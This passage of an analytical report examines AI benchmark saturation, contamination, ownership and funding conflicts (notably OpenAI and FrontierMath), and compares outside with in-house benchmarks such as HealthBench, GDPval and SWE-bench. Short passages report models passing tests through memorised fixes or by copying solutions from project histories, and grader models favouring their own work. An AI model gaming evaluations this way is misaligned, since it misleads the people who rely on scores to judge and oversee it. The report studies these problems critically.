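Age and size had the most consistent links with saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, although this trend on its own could be due to chance. Larger tests were less often saturated, but this is partly a result of how the saturation index is calculated. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 87%, the index is 0.93 for a test with 250 items, 0.80 with 2,500 and 0.50 with 25,000. A larger test can detect smaller differences between models, but its questions do not necessarily stay difficult for longer.

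Expert-written benchmarks had an advantage over crowdsourced ones, but few other design choices seemed to matter. The answer format made no clear difference. Benchmarks in several languages seemed to last longer than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

Akhtar and colleagues found no benefit from keeping tests private and concluded that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. Their sample had only four private benchmarks, which is too few to rule out a large benefit. If half of public tests were saturated but only a quarter of private ones, two or more of the four private tests would still be saturated about 26% of the time, and private tests would seem to do no better. But even a test that no model has seen can saturate because models have become better at the task.

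FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, became saturated in 14 months. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch AI normally excludes the set's two public problems, out of 43, when it scores models, so GPT-6 Astra probably solved 40 of 41.

The two scores are not directly comparable, because Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7 in between. But the corrections can explain only part of the rise. Even if the best model of July 2025 had solved all 12 corrected problems and been wrongly marked incorrect on each, it would have scored only about a third on the new set. OpenAI also has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, which makes it harder to be sure that the remaining gain reflects mathematical ability alone.

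Humanity's Last Exam has remained difficult for somewhat longer. The best score on its text questions rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 61.4% in September 2026. In February 2026 the record was still 48.4%, according to Live Science, slightly below the 50% that the organisers had thought plausible by the end of 2025.

The organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam, on 22 September 2026. By late October, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which explains how the company ranks models, listed the original exam as a "legacy" evaluation and used HLE-Diamond instead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reportedly scored 80.2% on the new set, while the best model from the fourth-placed company scored 44.9%. HLE-Diamond can therefore still separate companies' models, but it may not separate the best ones for long.

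## Who owns the questions, who can see them and who paid

A developer that has seen a benchmark's questions can raise its model's score without making the model any better, so anyone reading the score needs to know who had access. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath learned only after the benchmark was public that OpenAI owned their work and could see most of the solutions.

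### How OpenAI came to own FrontierMath

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot version of FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise.

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It can see every problem statement and the solutions to all but 50 problems, which Epoch planned to keep as a held-out set. Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and answers with anyone else, including rivals such as Google.

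Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. It had asked for permission to name OpenAI, but OpenAI agreed only ahead of announcing its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, and Epoch updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support. Epoch did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them until January 2025, after people had begun asking on online forums.

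The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that contributors signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and that most believed only Epoch would use their work. A mathematician who did not want to help OpenAI improve its models therefore had no chance to refuse.

### What Epoch could have told its contributors

Epoch AI gave two accounts of what its contract allowed. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing both who funded the benchmark and OpenAI's access to much of it. He added that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open with the contributing mathematicians. Later that month, Epoch wrote that the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

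Both accounts could be true if the contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI but let it disclose funding from an unnamed AI company. Besiroglu also wrote that Epoch had told some mathematicians about funding from an AI company without naming the company. Such a contract would explain why nobody heard OpenAI's name, but not why many contributors heard nothing about the funding.

Epoch's statements about the held-out set also conflicted. Besiroglu described it as if it already existed, but Epoch's project lead, Elliot Glazer, said Epoch was still developing it, according to bruce, an Effective Altruism Forum member who collected statements from both sides without independently checking them. So when OpenAI announced its 25% score, Epoch had no finished set of unseen problems to check it against.

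### Whether OpenAI gained an unfair advantage

OpenAI's staff denied using FrontierMath to improve their models. In statements that bruce reproduces, they said they had not trained on the problems, on anything derived from them, or on other data aimed at the benchmark. They also said they downloaded the problems long after fixing o3's training data, and looked at the results only after choosing which version of o3 to announce. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

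Critics objected that outsiders could not enforce or check a verbal agreement. They also pointed out that a developer can benefit from a test without training on it. Suppose a company has 20 versions of a model, each able to solve 25% of problems, and runs them all on a test of 180 problems. By chance, the best of the 20 will score about 31% on average, and the company can publish that score. (This assumes that each version's luck is independent, which exaggerates the effect.)

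*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a report that Meta tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and published only the strongest. If OpenAI's account is accurate, it did not do this with o3, because it chose the version before seeing the scores.

The economist Paul Romer wanted a test on problems "that no one at OpenAI had seen in advance". In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he argued that the planned held-out set of 50 problems would not provide one, since OpenAI would own and see the problem statements. OpenAI could, for example, pay mathematicians to solve the problems or train a model on similar ones. There is no evidence that it has done either.

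Hiding the statements would also protect them only briefly. Truong and colleagues point out that anyone who tests a model through a company's online service has to send the full text of each question, which the company may store. Once Epoch had tested one OpenAI model this way, OpenAI's servers would have received the statements even without the agreement, so Romer's objection matters most for the first test.

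Epoch later tested the released version of o3 and got a lower score than OpenAI had announced. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports some possible reasons. The benchmark had grown from 180 problems to 290, so the two scores may cover different questions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another benchmark, said the released o3 was a different model from the one it had tested earlier, and that every released version used less computing power than that one. The drop is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems. The criticism that Epoch and OpenAI kept their arrangement quiet is much better supported than the claim that o3's score was false.

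### What Epoch changed

Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish the same information. It now discloses on FrontierMath's results pages that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it, with a link to a longer conflict-of-interest statement. It gives the same notice for Tier 4, the hardest section.

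Epoch AI has also tried a different arrangement for Open Problems, a newer collection of unsolved problems. On the collection's page, its FrontierMath team offers paid access to the verifiers, the programs that check proposed solutions, and commits to granting access uniformly and never exclusively. A company that buys access can test its models as often as it likes, and its rivals can buy the same access. Because the problems are unsolved, no answer key can leak before someone finds the first solution.

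Epoch AI still takes money from companies whose models it tests. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* opens with a note that Google commissioned the work and Epoch kept editorial control. In the evaluation, Google's model set records of 29% on FrontierMath's main set and 10% on Tier 4. Epoch sells such evaluations to other developers too. A reader who knows who paid can look for signs of favouritism or wait for someone else to repeat the test, which FrontierMath's contributors and early readers had no reason to do.

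### Open questions and private ones

Publishing a benchmark's questions lets anyone check them, but makes contamination much more likely. Truong and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy programming problems from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones. If the old and new problems had been equally hard for GPT-4, the chance of such a split would be about 1 in 185,000. The new problems may have been somewhat harder, but memorisation more likely explains most of the gap.

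Keeping questions private reduces this risk, but outsiders then have to trust the organiser because they can't check whether the questions match the benchmark's name, whether the answers are correct, or whether one developer got early access. This is why outsiders could audit Humanity's Last Exam but not most of FrontierMath.

Funders sometimes decide whether a benchmark will be public. Snorkel AI and Innovate UK, for example, both require an open benchmark. Anthropic advises builders to make sure, where possible and useful, that models have not seen the test. A team that publishes everything can follow this advice for its first results, but will find it much harder a year later.

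Truong and colleagues propose that organisers keep a benchmark's questions and answers secret but publish what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They compare this compromise with the SAT, the American university entrance test, whose organisers keep current questions secret but publish the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

They also use economic models to argue that some secrecy improves incentives. In one model, an employer rewards a worker for two tasks. The worker will neglect one task if she knows that the other counts for most of the reward, so not knowing which counts more gives her a reason to work on both. A developer that doesn't know how much weight a benchmark gives to mathematics or biology may likewise try to improve its AI model in both subjects. The result depends on the worker being cautious and knowing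 more than the employer about which task she does best, so it will not hold for every developer.

Publishing a detailed plan of a benchmark while keeping its questions private protects against memorisation better than against wrong answers. For example, a historian can't find a wrong date in a history exam by reading only the plan. Organisers can reduce this problem by letting outside experts inspect the private questions under a confidentiality agreement, or by replacing some questions each year and publishing the old ones. Truong and colleagues also recommend replacing hidden questions regularly, because questions can leak through repeated testing.

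### What a held-out set can detect

A gap between a model's scores on the visible and held-out questions is good evidence of contamination only if the organiser chose the held-out ones at random and the gap is too large to be due to chance.

Suppose a clean model, meaning one that has seen none of the questions, solves a share p of them. With n₁ held-out questions and n₂ others, the standard error of the gap is

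SE = √[ p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂ ]

For a model that scores about 50%, with 50 held-out questions and 250 others, the standard error of the gap between its scores on the two sets is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/250), or 7.7 percentage points. A clean model's gap will be less than twice the standard error about 95% of the time, so a gap below about 15 points could be due to chance.

The table gives the same threshold for other sizes, again with scores near 50%.

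| Held-out questions | Other questions | Gap that chance can explain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | 15 points |
| 50 | 2,500 | 14 points |
| 150 | 150 | 11 points |
| 500 | 2,500 | 5 points |

Adding visible questions hardly helps if the held-out set stays small. With 50 held-out questions, the threshold would still be about 14 points even if the visible set were unlimited.

A check based on 50 questions can easily miss serious contamination. Suppose a model can solve half the questions by itself and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the other visible ones. It will score about 60% on the visible questions and 50% on the hidden ones. That 10-point difference is large enough to change many rankings, but the measured gap would exceed the 15-point threshold only about a quarter of the time.

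FrontierMath allows a better comparison because other companies do not have OpenAI's access. If the 50 held-out problems are harder than the rest, models from Google and Anthropic should also do worse on them. If only OpenAI's models do worse, contamination becomes more likely. Epoch could also publish the held-out score by itself. A model that solves 48 of 50 problems whose solutions its developer has never seen is clearly good at such problems, whatever it scores on the others.

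Even a large held-out set can miss some ways of preparing for a test. If a developer paid mathematicians to write thousands of training problems in FrontierMath's style, its model would improve on both the visible and hidden problems, so there would be no gap between the two scores. Some of that improvement would be real mathematical skill, but the score might overstate how well the model handles other kinds of mathematics.

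Testing models on a held-out set also exposes the questions. Truong and colleagues report that Scale AI, which runs several private benchmarks, tries to limit this by excluding models that may have been exposed to its questions in earlier tests. An organiser could also run a model on its own computers, but only if the developer provides a copy.

### The private questions in Humanity's Last Exam

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam created a private set of questions to check whether models were overfitting, or adapting to the public questions without improving more generally. They have not published any results from it. Scale AI states on its results page for the exam, updated in September 2026, that it reports no scores on the private set.

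The exam's public scores have risen a great deal since early 2025, and the private set could help show how much of the rise, if any, is due to contamination. But as long as nobody publishes results on the private set, readers can't tell, and developers have little reason to worry that anyone will expose them.

In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, the regularly updated form of Humanity's Last Exam, and replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the held-out set. The harder questions can no longer be used to detect contamination, because developers can now see them.

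Moving questions out of the private set could also distort later comparisons with the original exam. Suppose a model would score 50% on both the public and private sets without contamination. If the organisers remove many of the hardest private questions, it might score 55% on the rest. If contamination had also raised its public score to 55%, comparing the two scores would no longer reveal the contamination. The organisers can correct for this if they have saved models' earlier answers to each private question.

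The organisers also have a second private set, built from submissions that arrived after the exam's release. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes these questions as similar in difficulty and quality to the originals and reports plans to use them in future evaluations. The organisers did not choose them at random from the same pool as the public questions, so a gap between scores on the two sets could come from differences in who contributed. To measure how the sets differ, the organisers would need to test several models on both, ideally including some released before the exam.

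### Sponsors with something to sell

Companies that pay for benchmarks often sell AI models or sell data to AI developers. These ties are well documented, but evidence that they have changed a benchmark's results is much harder to find.

| Organisation | Documented interest | Possible conflict, not shown to have affected results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Owns the 300 problems it commissioned for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset | Could use the problems to train models or choose between versions |
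| Epoch AI | Sells evaluations to developers whose models it ranks | Could treat paying customers more favourably |
| Scale AI | Sells training data to developers; helped to fund and run Humanity's Last Exam | Could sell clients data that resembles the exam |
| Snorkel AI | Sells data services; provides data work to the teams it supports | Could use early knowledge of their tasks to sell training data |
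| Google | Owns Kaggle, where entrants in its hackathon built and ran their tests | Could study entries before other developers see them |

Truong and colleagues argue that Scale AI undermines its private benchmarks by also writing training data for clients. The training data and test questions may share patterns, which would give clients' models an advantage even if Scale never gave anyone a test question. This is plausible, but they do not measure how large the advantage is.

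Humanity's Last Exam has a similar risk. According to Scale AI, the exam's reviewers came from Outlier, the company's own platform for hiring experts. A chemist who reviewed exam questions one month could write training questions for a client the next, and might reuse an idea without noticing. Most of the exam is now public and any developer can study it, so the client's advantage would have been greatest before release, though it would last longer on the private questions.

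Some of the contributors listed in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* worked at Microsoft, which develops its own models. This is a minor concern, because each contributor knew the answers to only a few questions. The paper names Scale AI as a source of support, but its authors, including dozens of Scale employees, declare no competing interests. The declaration does not mention that Scale sells data to the developers of some of the models in the results.

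Data companies may also benefit from publicising models' weaknesses. If a new benchmark shows that models are bad at tax law, developers have a reason to buy training data about tax law. Scale AI and Snorkel AI could gain from this even if they treat every model equally. This incentive is a reason to check whether the tasks resemble real work. It does not mean that the companies' benchmarks are too hard or measure the wrong things, and people who sell data may know a lot about where models fail.

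Kaggle's position is different because its owner, Google, is one of the companies that the hackathon's tests will measure. Google could see entries before the public did, but early access to a small set of games that it was about to publish anyway would give it little advantage. The risk would be greater if Kaggle hosted a long-running private benchmark, because Google would have access for as long as its rivals were shut out.

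### Questions too dangerous for an open call

Humanity's Last Exam banned questions related to weapons of mass destruction. Governments and developers want to know whether models could help someone build such weapons, but an open call for questions is a poor way to find out.

A good question comes with a correct answer and a detailed explanation, which help reviewers and are harmless for most subjects. The main problem is that the explanation for a question about making a weapon could be more dangerous than anything a model says in response. A prize for the hardest questions would also encourage contributors to include rare and specific knowledge, which organisers would least want to collect from strangers.

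Many people would see each question before the organisers could decide whether it was safe. The website for Humanity's Last Exam sent every draft to models from several companies, and up to three reviewers then read each one that passed. A public release would let anyone read the questions, and a call for error reports would invite people to discuss the details. Even a list of scores can cause harm if a would-be attacker can use it to find the most useful model.

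Organisers handle questions about dangerous knowledge more privately. They may recruit a few specialists whose backgrounds they can check, restrict access to the questions, and publish only general results. They can also test related knowledge that is not dangerous by itself. Anthropic, for example, asks people with proposals on sensitive national security risks to apply by describing the threat and how they would measure it, instead of inviting finished questions from the public.

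These precautions also make the tests harder to check. A specialist outside the group can't report a wrong answer, and a developer that pays for the test may be the only one to see the full results. A government body could have a second group of vetted experts solve a sample of the questions without seeing the answers. This would catch some errors without publishing anything, although there may be few qualified people who didn't help write the test.

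## How outside benchmarks compare with those built by AI companies

AI companies that build their own benchmarks often hire outside specialists to write the tasks, much as Epoch AI did for FrontierMath. These benchmarks are still in-house because the companies control them. OpenAI's HealthBench and GDPval are well-documented examples.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test how well language models handle conversations about health. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians helped build it. They had practised in 60 countries and covered 26 specialties and 49 languages. The article doesn't say how OpenAI recruited them or what it paid.

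OpenAI's benchmark has 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or clinician. Language models generated some of them, and others came from people trying to make a model fail. OpenAI also selected the conversations for difficulty, so an in-house benchmark can lean towards hard cases just as an open call that filters submissions for difficulty does.

HealthBench uses 48,562 scoring criteria written by physicians, almost ten per conversation, instead of a single answer key. A language model checks which criteria each response meets. For example, if a parent asks about a child's fever, the criteria might give 5 points for asking the child's age, 10 for listing the signs that need urgent care and 5 for avoiding jargon. A response that meets only the first two criteria would earn 15 of 20 points, or 75%. This method can test advice that has no single right answer, which Humanity's Last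 Exam had to exclude.

OpenAI also published physicians' judgements, so outsiders could examine how consistent the scoring is. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, most of which had two judges. If every case had one correct verdict and the judges made mistakes independently, each would be wrong about 13% of the time. But some questions, such as whether a model asked for enough background, may have no correct verdict, so 22.5% is not an error rate.

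Most of the variation in physicians' verdicts depended on the individual case. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% and differences between physicians for only 2.4%, so a few unusually strict physicians did not cause the disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. OpenAI could therefore settle some disputes by adding missing details, though this would remove only a small part of the disagreement.

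In 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a harder version of HealthBench, together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product for doctors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on the benchmark when running in that product, while responses written by doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. About a third of the examples came from doctors looking for weaknesses in models, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

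That selection probably didn't favour GPT-5.4, since it picked conversations that are difficult for models. But the scoring may have favoured it. Awarding points for each thing a response covers can reward long answers, and a doctor may write a short one because a colleague would know the rest. The result is good evidence that GPT-5.4 met more of OpenAI's criteria than the doctors did, but weaker evidence that its advice would be better for patients.

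### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on professional work. OpenAI chose nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, then picked the occupations within them that had the highest total earnings and consisted mainly of computer work. This gave 44 occupations with 30 tasks each, or 1,320 tasks. OpenAI could keep hiring until it had at least five professionals for every occupation. Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, depended on who chose to submit questions, which is partly why engineering makes up only 4% of it.

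The plan leaves out manual work and tasks that depend on talking to other people or using a company's private software. The 220 tasks that OpenAI released cover only 14% of the job tasks in the US government's database of occupations.

OpenAI accepted fewer than a tenth of the experts who applied to write tasks. Applicants needed at least four years' experience, and the average was 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. The paper says OpenAI paid the experts well but doesn't give the amount. Each expert turned a piece of real work into a request, usually with reference files, and supplied the finished product. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

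OpenAI's models screened each submission for obvious faults, such as a task that seemed to take only five minutes. A generalist then checked that it met the project's rules, and someone from the same occupation checked that a colleague could complete it with the files provided. A third reviewer worked with the writer until the task was ready. Tasks received five human reviews on average, far more attention than a question in Humanity's Last Exam got. Still, the experts who later graded the work rated 89% of tasks as well specified. They thought about 8% gave too little detail and 2% gave too much.

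To score a model, graders from the occupation compare its work with the human expert's without being told which is which. In the original results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first, and graders judged its work at least as good as the expert's 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed instructions and calculated more accurately but lost points on formatting.

The test conditions differed between models. OpenAI ran Claude through the ordinary Claude app so that it could use a new feature for making files, and gave its own models web search and a tool for running code. Graders could also sometimes guess which model they were reading, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. These problems make the ranking less reliable, but they don't suggest that OpenAI biased the test in its own favor.

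OpenAI published the requests and reference files for the 220 tasks and kept the other 1,100 private. It also offers an automatic grader based on GPT-5, which agrees with human graders 66% of the time, compared with 71% between two humans. Agreement is lower when it grades OpenAI's strongest models, which Patwardhan and colleagues note fits earlier evidence that models favour their own work. Outsiders who can't afford human graders have to accept this weakness or change the scoring. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) scores 201 of the tasks with OpenAI's official criteria instead of comparisons with a human, so its results can't be compared with the 47.6%.

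### SWE-bench Verified

University researchers built SWE-bench in 2023 from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that a model receives a bug report and the code, and writes a fix. The fix must pass the tests that failed before the maintainers fixed the bug, without breaking any that already passed.

Academics built SWE-bench, and in 2024 OpenAI worked with them to remove faulty items. Three experienced developers independently reviewed each of 1,699 items, and 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark is a mixed case because academics chose the items, but OpenAI, whose models it evaluates, paid for the checks.

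The checks missed many serious faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 items and found serious faults in at least 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 items, the tests require details of the maintainers' solution that a correct fix does not need. For example, one item's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 26 items, the tests check for features that the description left out.

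Those 82 items are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The share could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362 items, but the 59.4% rate among the audited items would be far too high for the full set. OpenAI audited the items that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and tests that reject correct code make models fail. The items that o3 solved every time should have fewer such tests. They may have more tests so lenient that a wrong fix passes, but the audit gives no rate for those.

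If all 82 items were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and the benchmark's flaws may account for much of that slowdown. A model can still exceed this limit, however, by passing unfair tests for which it has memorized the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning mentioned the version of the software in which the required feature later appeared.

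OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each item for up to 15 turns to see what they had memorised. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some bug reports or fixes. Gemini reproduced one when given only its identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI.

### SWE-bench Pro

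In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter examined all of them and flagged 286. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and that review found 249 broken (34.1%).

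Models must have passed some of the broken tasks, because the best score had already reached 80.3% and only 66% to 73% of the tasks are sound. Some broken tasks have lenient tests, which let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Leaving those out, about 23% to 25% of tasks have faults that should block a correct solution, so a model should score at most 75% to 77%. The other four or five points of the best score must come from lucky guesses, memorised fixes or tasks that the auditors judged too harshly.

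A volunteer programmer without OpenAI's resources audited the whole set and reached a similar figure. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he reports that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. He raised the problem in the benchmark's public repository and says he got no reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

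OpenAI had some incentive to find faults, as FutureHouse did with Humanity's Last Exam, and it used its own agents to look for them. But the human engineers found more broken tasks than the agents did, and OpenAI had to admit that it had recommended a faulty test five months earlier.

### Error rates side by side

| Benchmark | Kind | Sample | Auditor | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
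| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | Outside | 321 text questions | FutureHouse | Published papers directly contradict the answer | 29% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all subjects | Outside | At least 200 public questions | The organisers | Experts disagree with the answer | 15.4% |
| FrontierMath, version 1 | Outside, paid for by OpenAI | All 350 problems | Epoch AI | Epoch corrected or removed the problem | 42% |
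| SWE-bench Pro | Outside | All 731 public tasks screened, 286 reviewed | OpenAI | Faulty tests or instructions | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Mixed | 138 of 500 items, chosen because o3 struggled | OpenAI | Faulty tests or description | 59.4% of the sample, at least 16.4% of all items |
| HealthBench | In-house | 29,511 graded cases | Borgohain and Mariathas, using OpenAI's data | Physicians disagree on whether a response meets a criterion | 22.5% |
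| GDPval | In-house | The full task set | Experts hired by OpenAI | Instructions give too little or too much detail | 10.7% |

The table doesn't support a ranking of outside, mixed and in-house benchmarks. GDPval has the lowest figure, but its graders were rating the clarity of instructions, and it has no answer key in which they could have found errors. The HealthBench figure concerns the grading of responses, so it would be above zero even if every criterion were medically perfect.

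Criteria written by experts can contain mistakes. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports errors in 3 of 45 sets of expert criteria from two finance benchmarks. In one, the figure given for Tesla's car sales in the fourth quarter of 2024 was the third-quarter figure. The error rate is 7%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. The paper also promotes an automatic method for writing criteria, so the method's developers benefit from finding faults in human ones. An equivalent check of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria would be a better measure of the benchmark's accuracy than the disagreement rate is.

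In a fair comparison, the same specialists would check random samples from each benchmark, using one definition of an error and without knowing who had built the benchmark. Each sample would need about 900 items to distinguish a 15% error rate from a 20% one with reasonable confidence, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500 in total.

### What only a company can measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that outside benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Outsiders can test a finished model, but they can't see how much of a company's work it does, so Anthropic says the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Anthropic does cite outside benchmarks as evidence of what models can do. One is CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce the results of published papers. Models scored about 20% on it in 2024 and saturated it fifteen months later.

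In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale that Epoch AI developed and Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", which means a person gives a general instruction and supervises while AI does most of the task. Anthropic put 26% of its work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. It put over 90% at AL3 or above and none at AL5.

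Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the index draws on internal records that outsiders cannot read, including Slack messages. If the rating model wrongly promoted a tenth of the AL3 work to AL4, a true AL4 share of about 19% would appear as 26%. The February figure is some evidence against such a bias. If Claude was already collaborating on most of the work then, the same bias would have produced several percent at AL4 instead of less than 1%. This reasoning fails if the rating model or the record-keeping changed in the meantime.

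Even if the rating is accurate, the 26% can be interpreted in more than one way. Staff may give Claude many small jobs that nobody would have done before, which would raise its share of the work without speeding up Anthropic's research.

METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined an earlier Anthropic argument on this subject, in the research section of the company's February 2026 risk report, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and METR criticised its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. The index uses work records instead of a survey, so only some of these objections would apply to it.

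*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, which may let them check more of the company's evidence. They could rate a random sample of the work and compare their ratings with the model's.

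### Cost, speed, access and upkeep

| Feature | Outside benchmarks | In-house benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $120,000 for GPQA; $500,000 in prizes for Humanity's Last Exam, plus reviewing | No total found; GDPval contains roughly $517,000 of expert work at median wages |
| Speed | About four months from open call to release for Humanity's Last Exam | No building times found for HealthBench or GDPval |
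| Specialist coverage | Over a hundred subjects in Humanity's Last Exam, very unevenly covered | 26 medical specialties in HealthBench; 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations in GDPval |
| Access to unreleased models | Only with the developer's permission | Full access to the company's own models, none to rivals' |
| Openness | Humanity's Last Exam mostly public; 12 FrontierMath problems public | HealthBench public; 220 of 1,320 GDPval tasks public |
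| Upkeep | Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath; a report of faults in SWE-bench Pro went unanswered | OpenAI built a harder HealthBench |
| Freedom to publish unwelcome results | METR criticised Anthropic's evidence; Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it as sponsor | OpenAI published a rival's lead on GDPval; nobody outside knows what it left unpublished |

The $517,000 comes from Patwardhan and colleagues' estimate that the average GDPval task represents $391 of work at the median wage for the occupation (1,320 × $391). This total excludes reviews, and OpenAI probably paid more than the median to people with 14 years' experience. But some experts may have adapted work they had already done, which would have taken less time.

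Running GDPval properly is also expensive. In the original results, each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three people graded each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons for each model. Each comparison takes a little over an hour, so at about $47 an hour, grading one model costs at least $94,000 if graders look at one model at a time. A full run of OSWorld 2.0 with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $7,800. Few universities could pay for GDPval's method every time a new model appears.

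Building benchmarks quickly matters more than it used to. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now take only months to saturate tests that their builders expected to last for years. A company can pay people to work on a benchmark full time, but Humanity's Last Exam took four months, which suggests that volunteers with a deadline can be quick too.

An in-house benchmark can be more open than an outside one. Borgohain and Mariathas could analyse OpenAI's HealthBench because the company had released the physicians' judgements. Outsiders can do much less with FrontierMath, which an independent organisation runs. Publishing the tasks also lets others check a company's reported scores. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes reproducing OpenAI's reported GPT-5.4 result to validate the center's own setup. In the process,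 its team found and repaired problems in the harness.

### What companies cite when they release a model

Developers usually publish a *system card* with a major new model, describing the model's abilities, risks and test results. OpenAI says it reports external and internal benchmarks with each release and uses the results to help make decisions about deployment and safety.

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 uses all three kinds of benchmark. It includes BBQ, the outside test of social bias, and 477 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified. It also includes HealthBench and tests built from OpenAI's internal code changes and research problems. Readers could rerun the public tests on GPT-5, but they had to rely on OpenAI's reported results for the tests built from its own work.

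Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from 2026, shows how an outside method can rest on private data. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the card, Anthropic adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. The index treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as

1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. Fitting all the scores together places every model on one scale, even if two models never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they took.

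Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the public data with the internal data, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's published scores. Outsiders can check the formula but not most of the scores that go into it. But Epoch and METR tested the model before its release, which gave readers some evidence from outside the company.

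### The case for each kind

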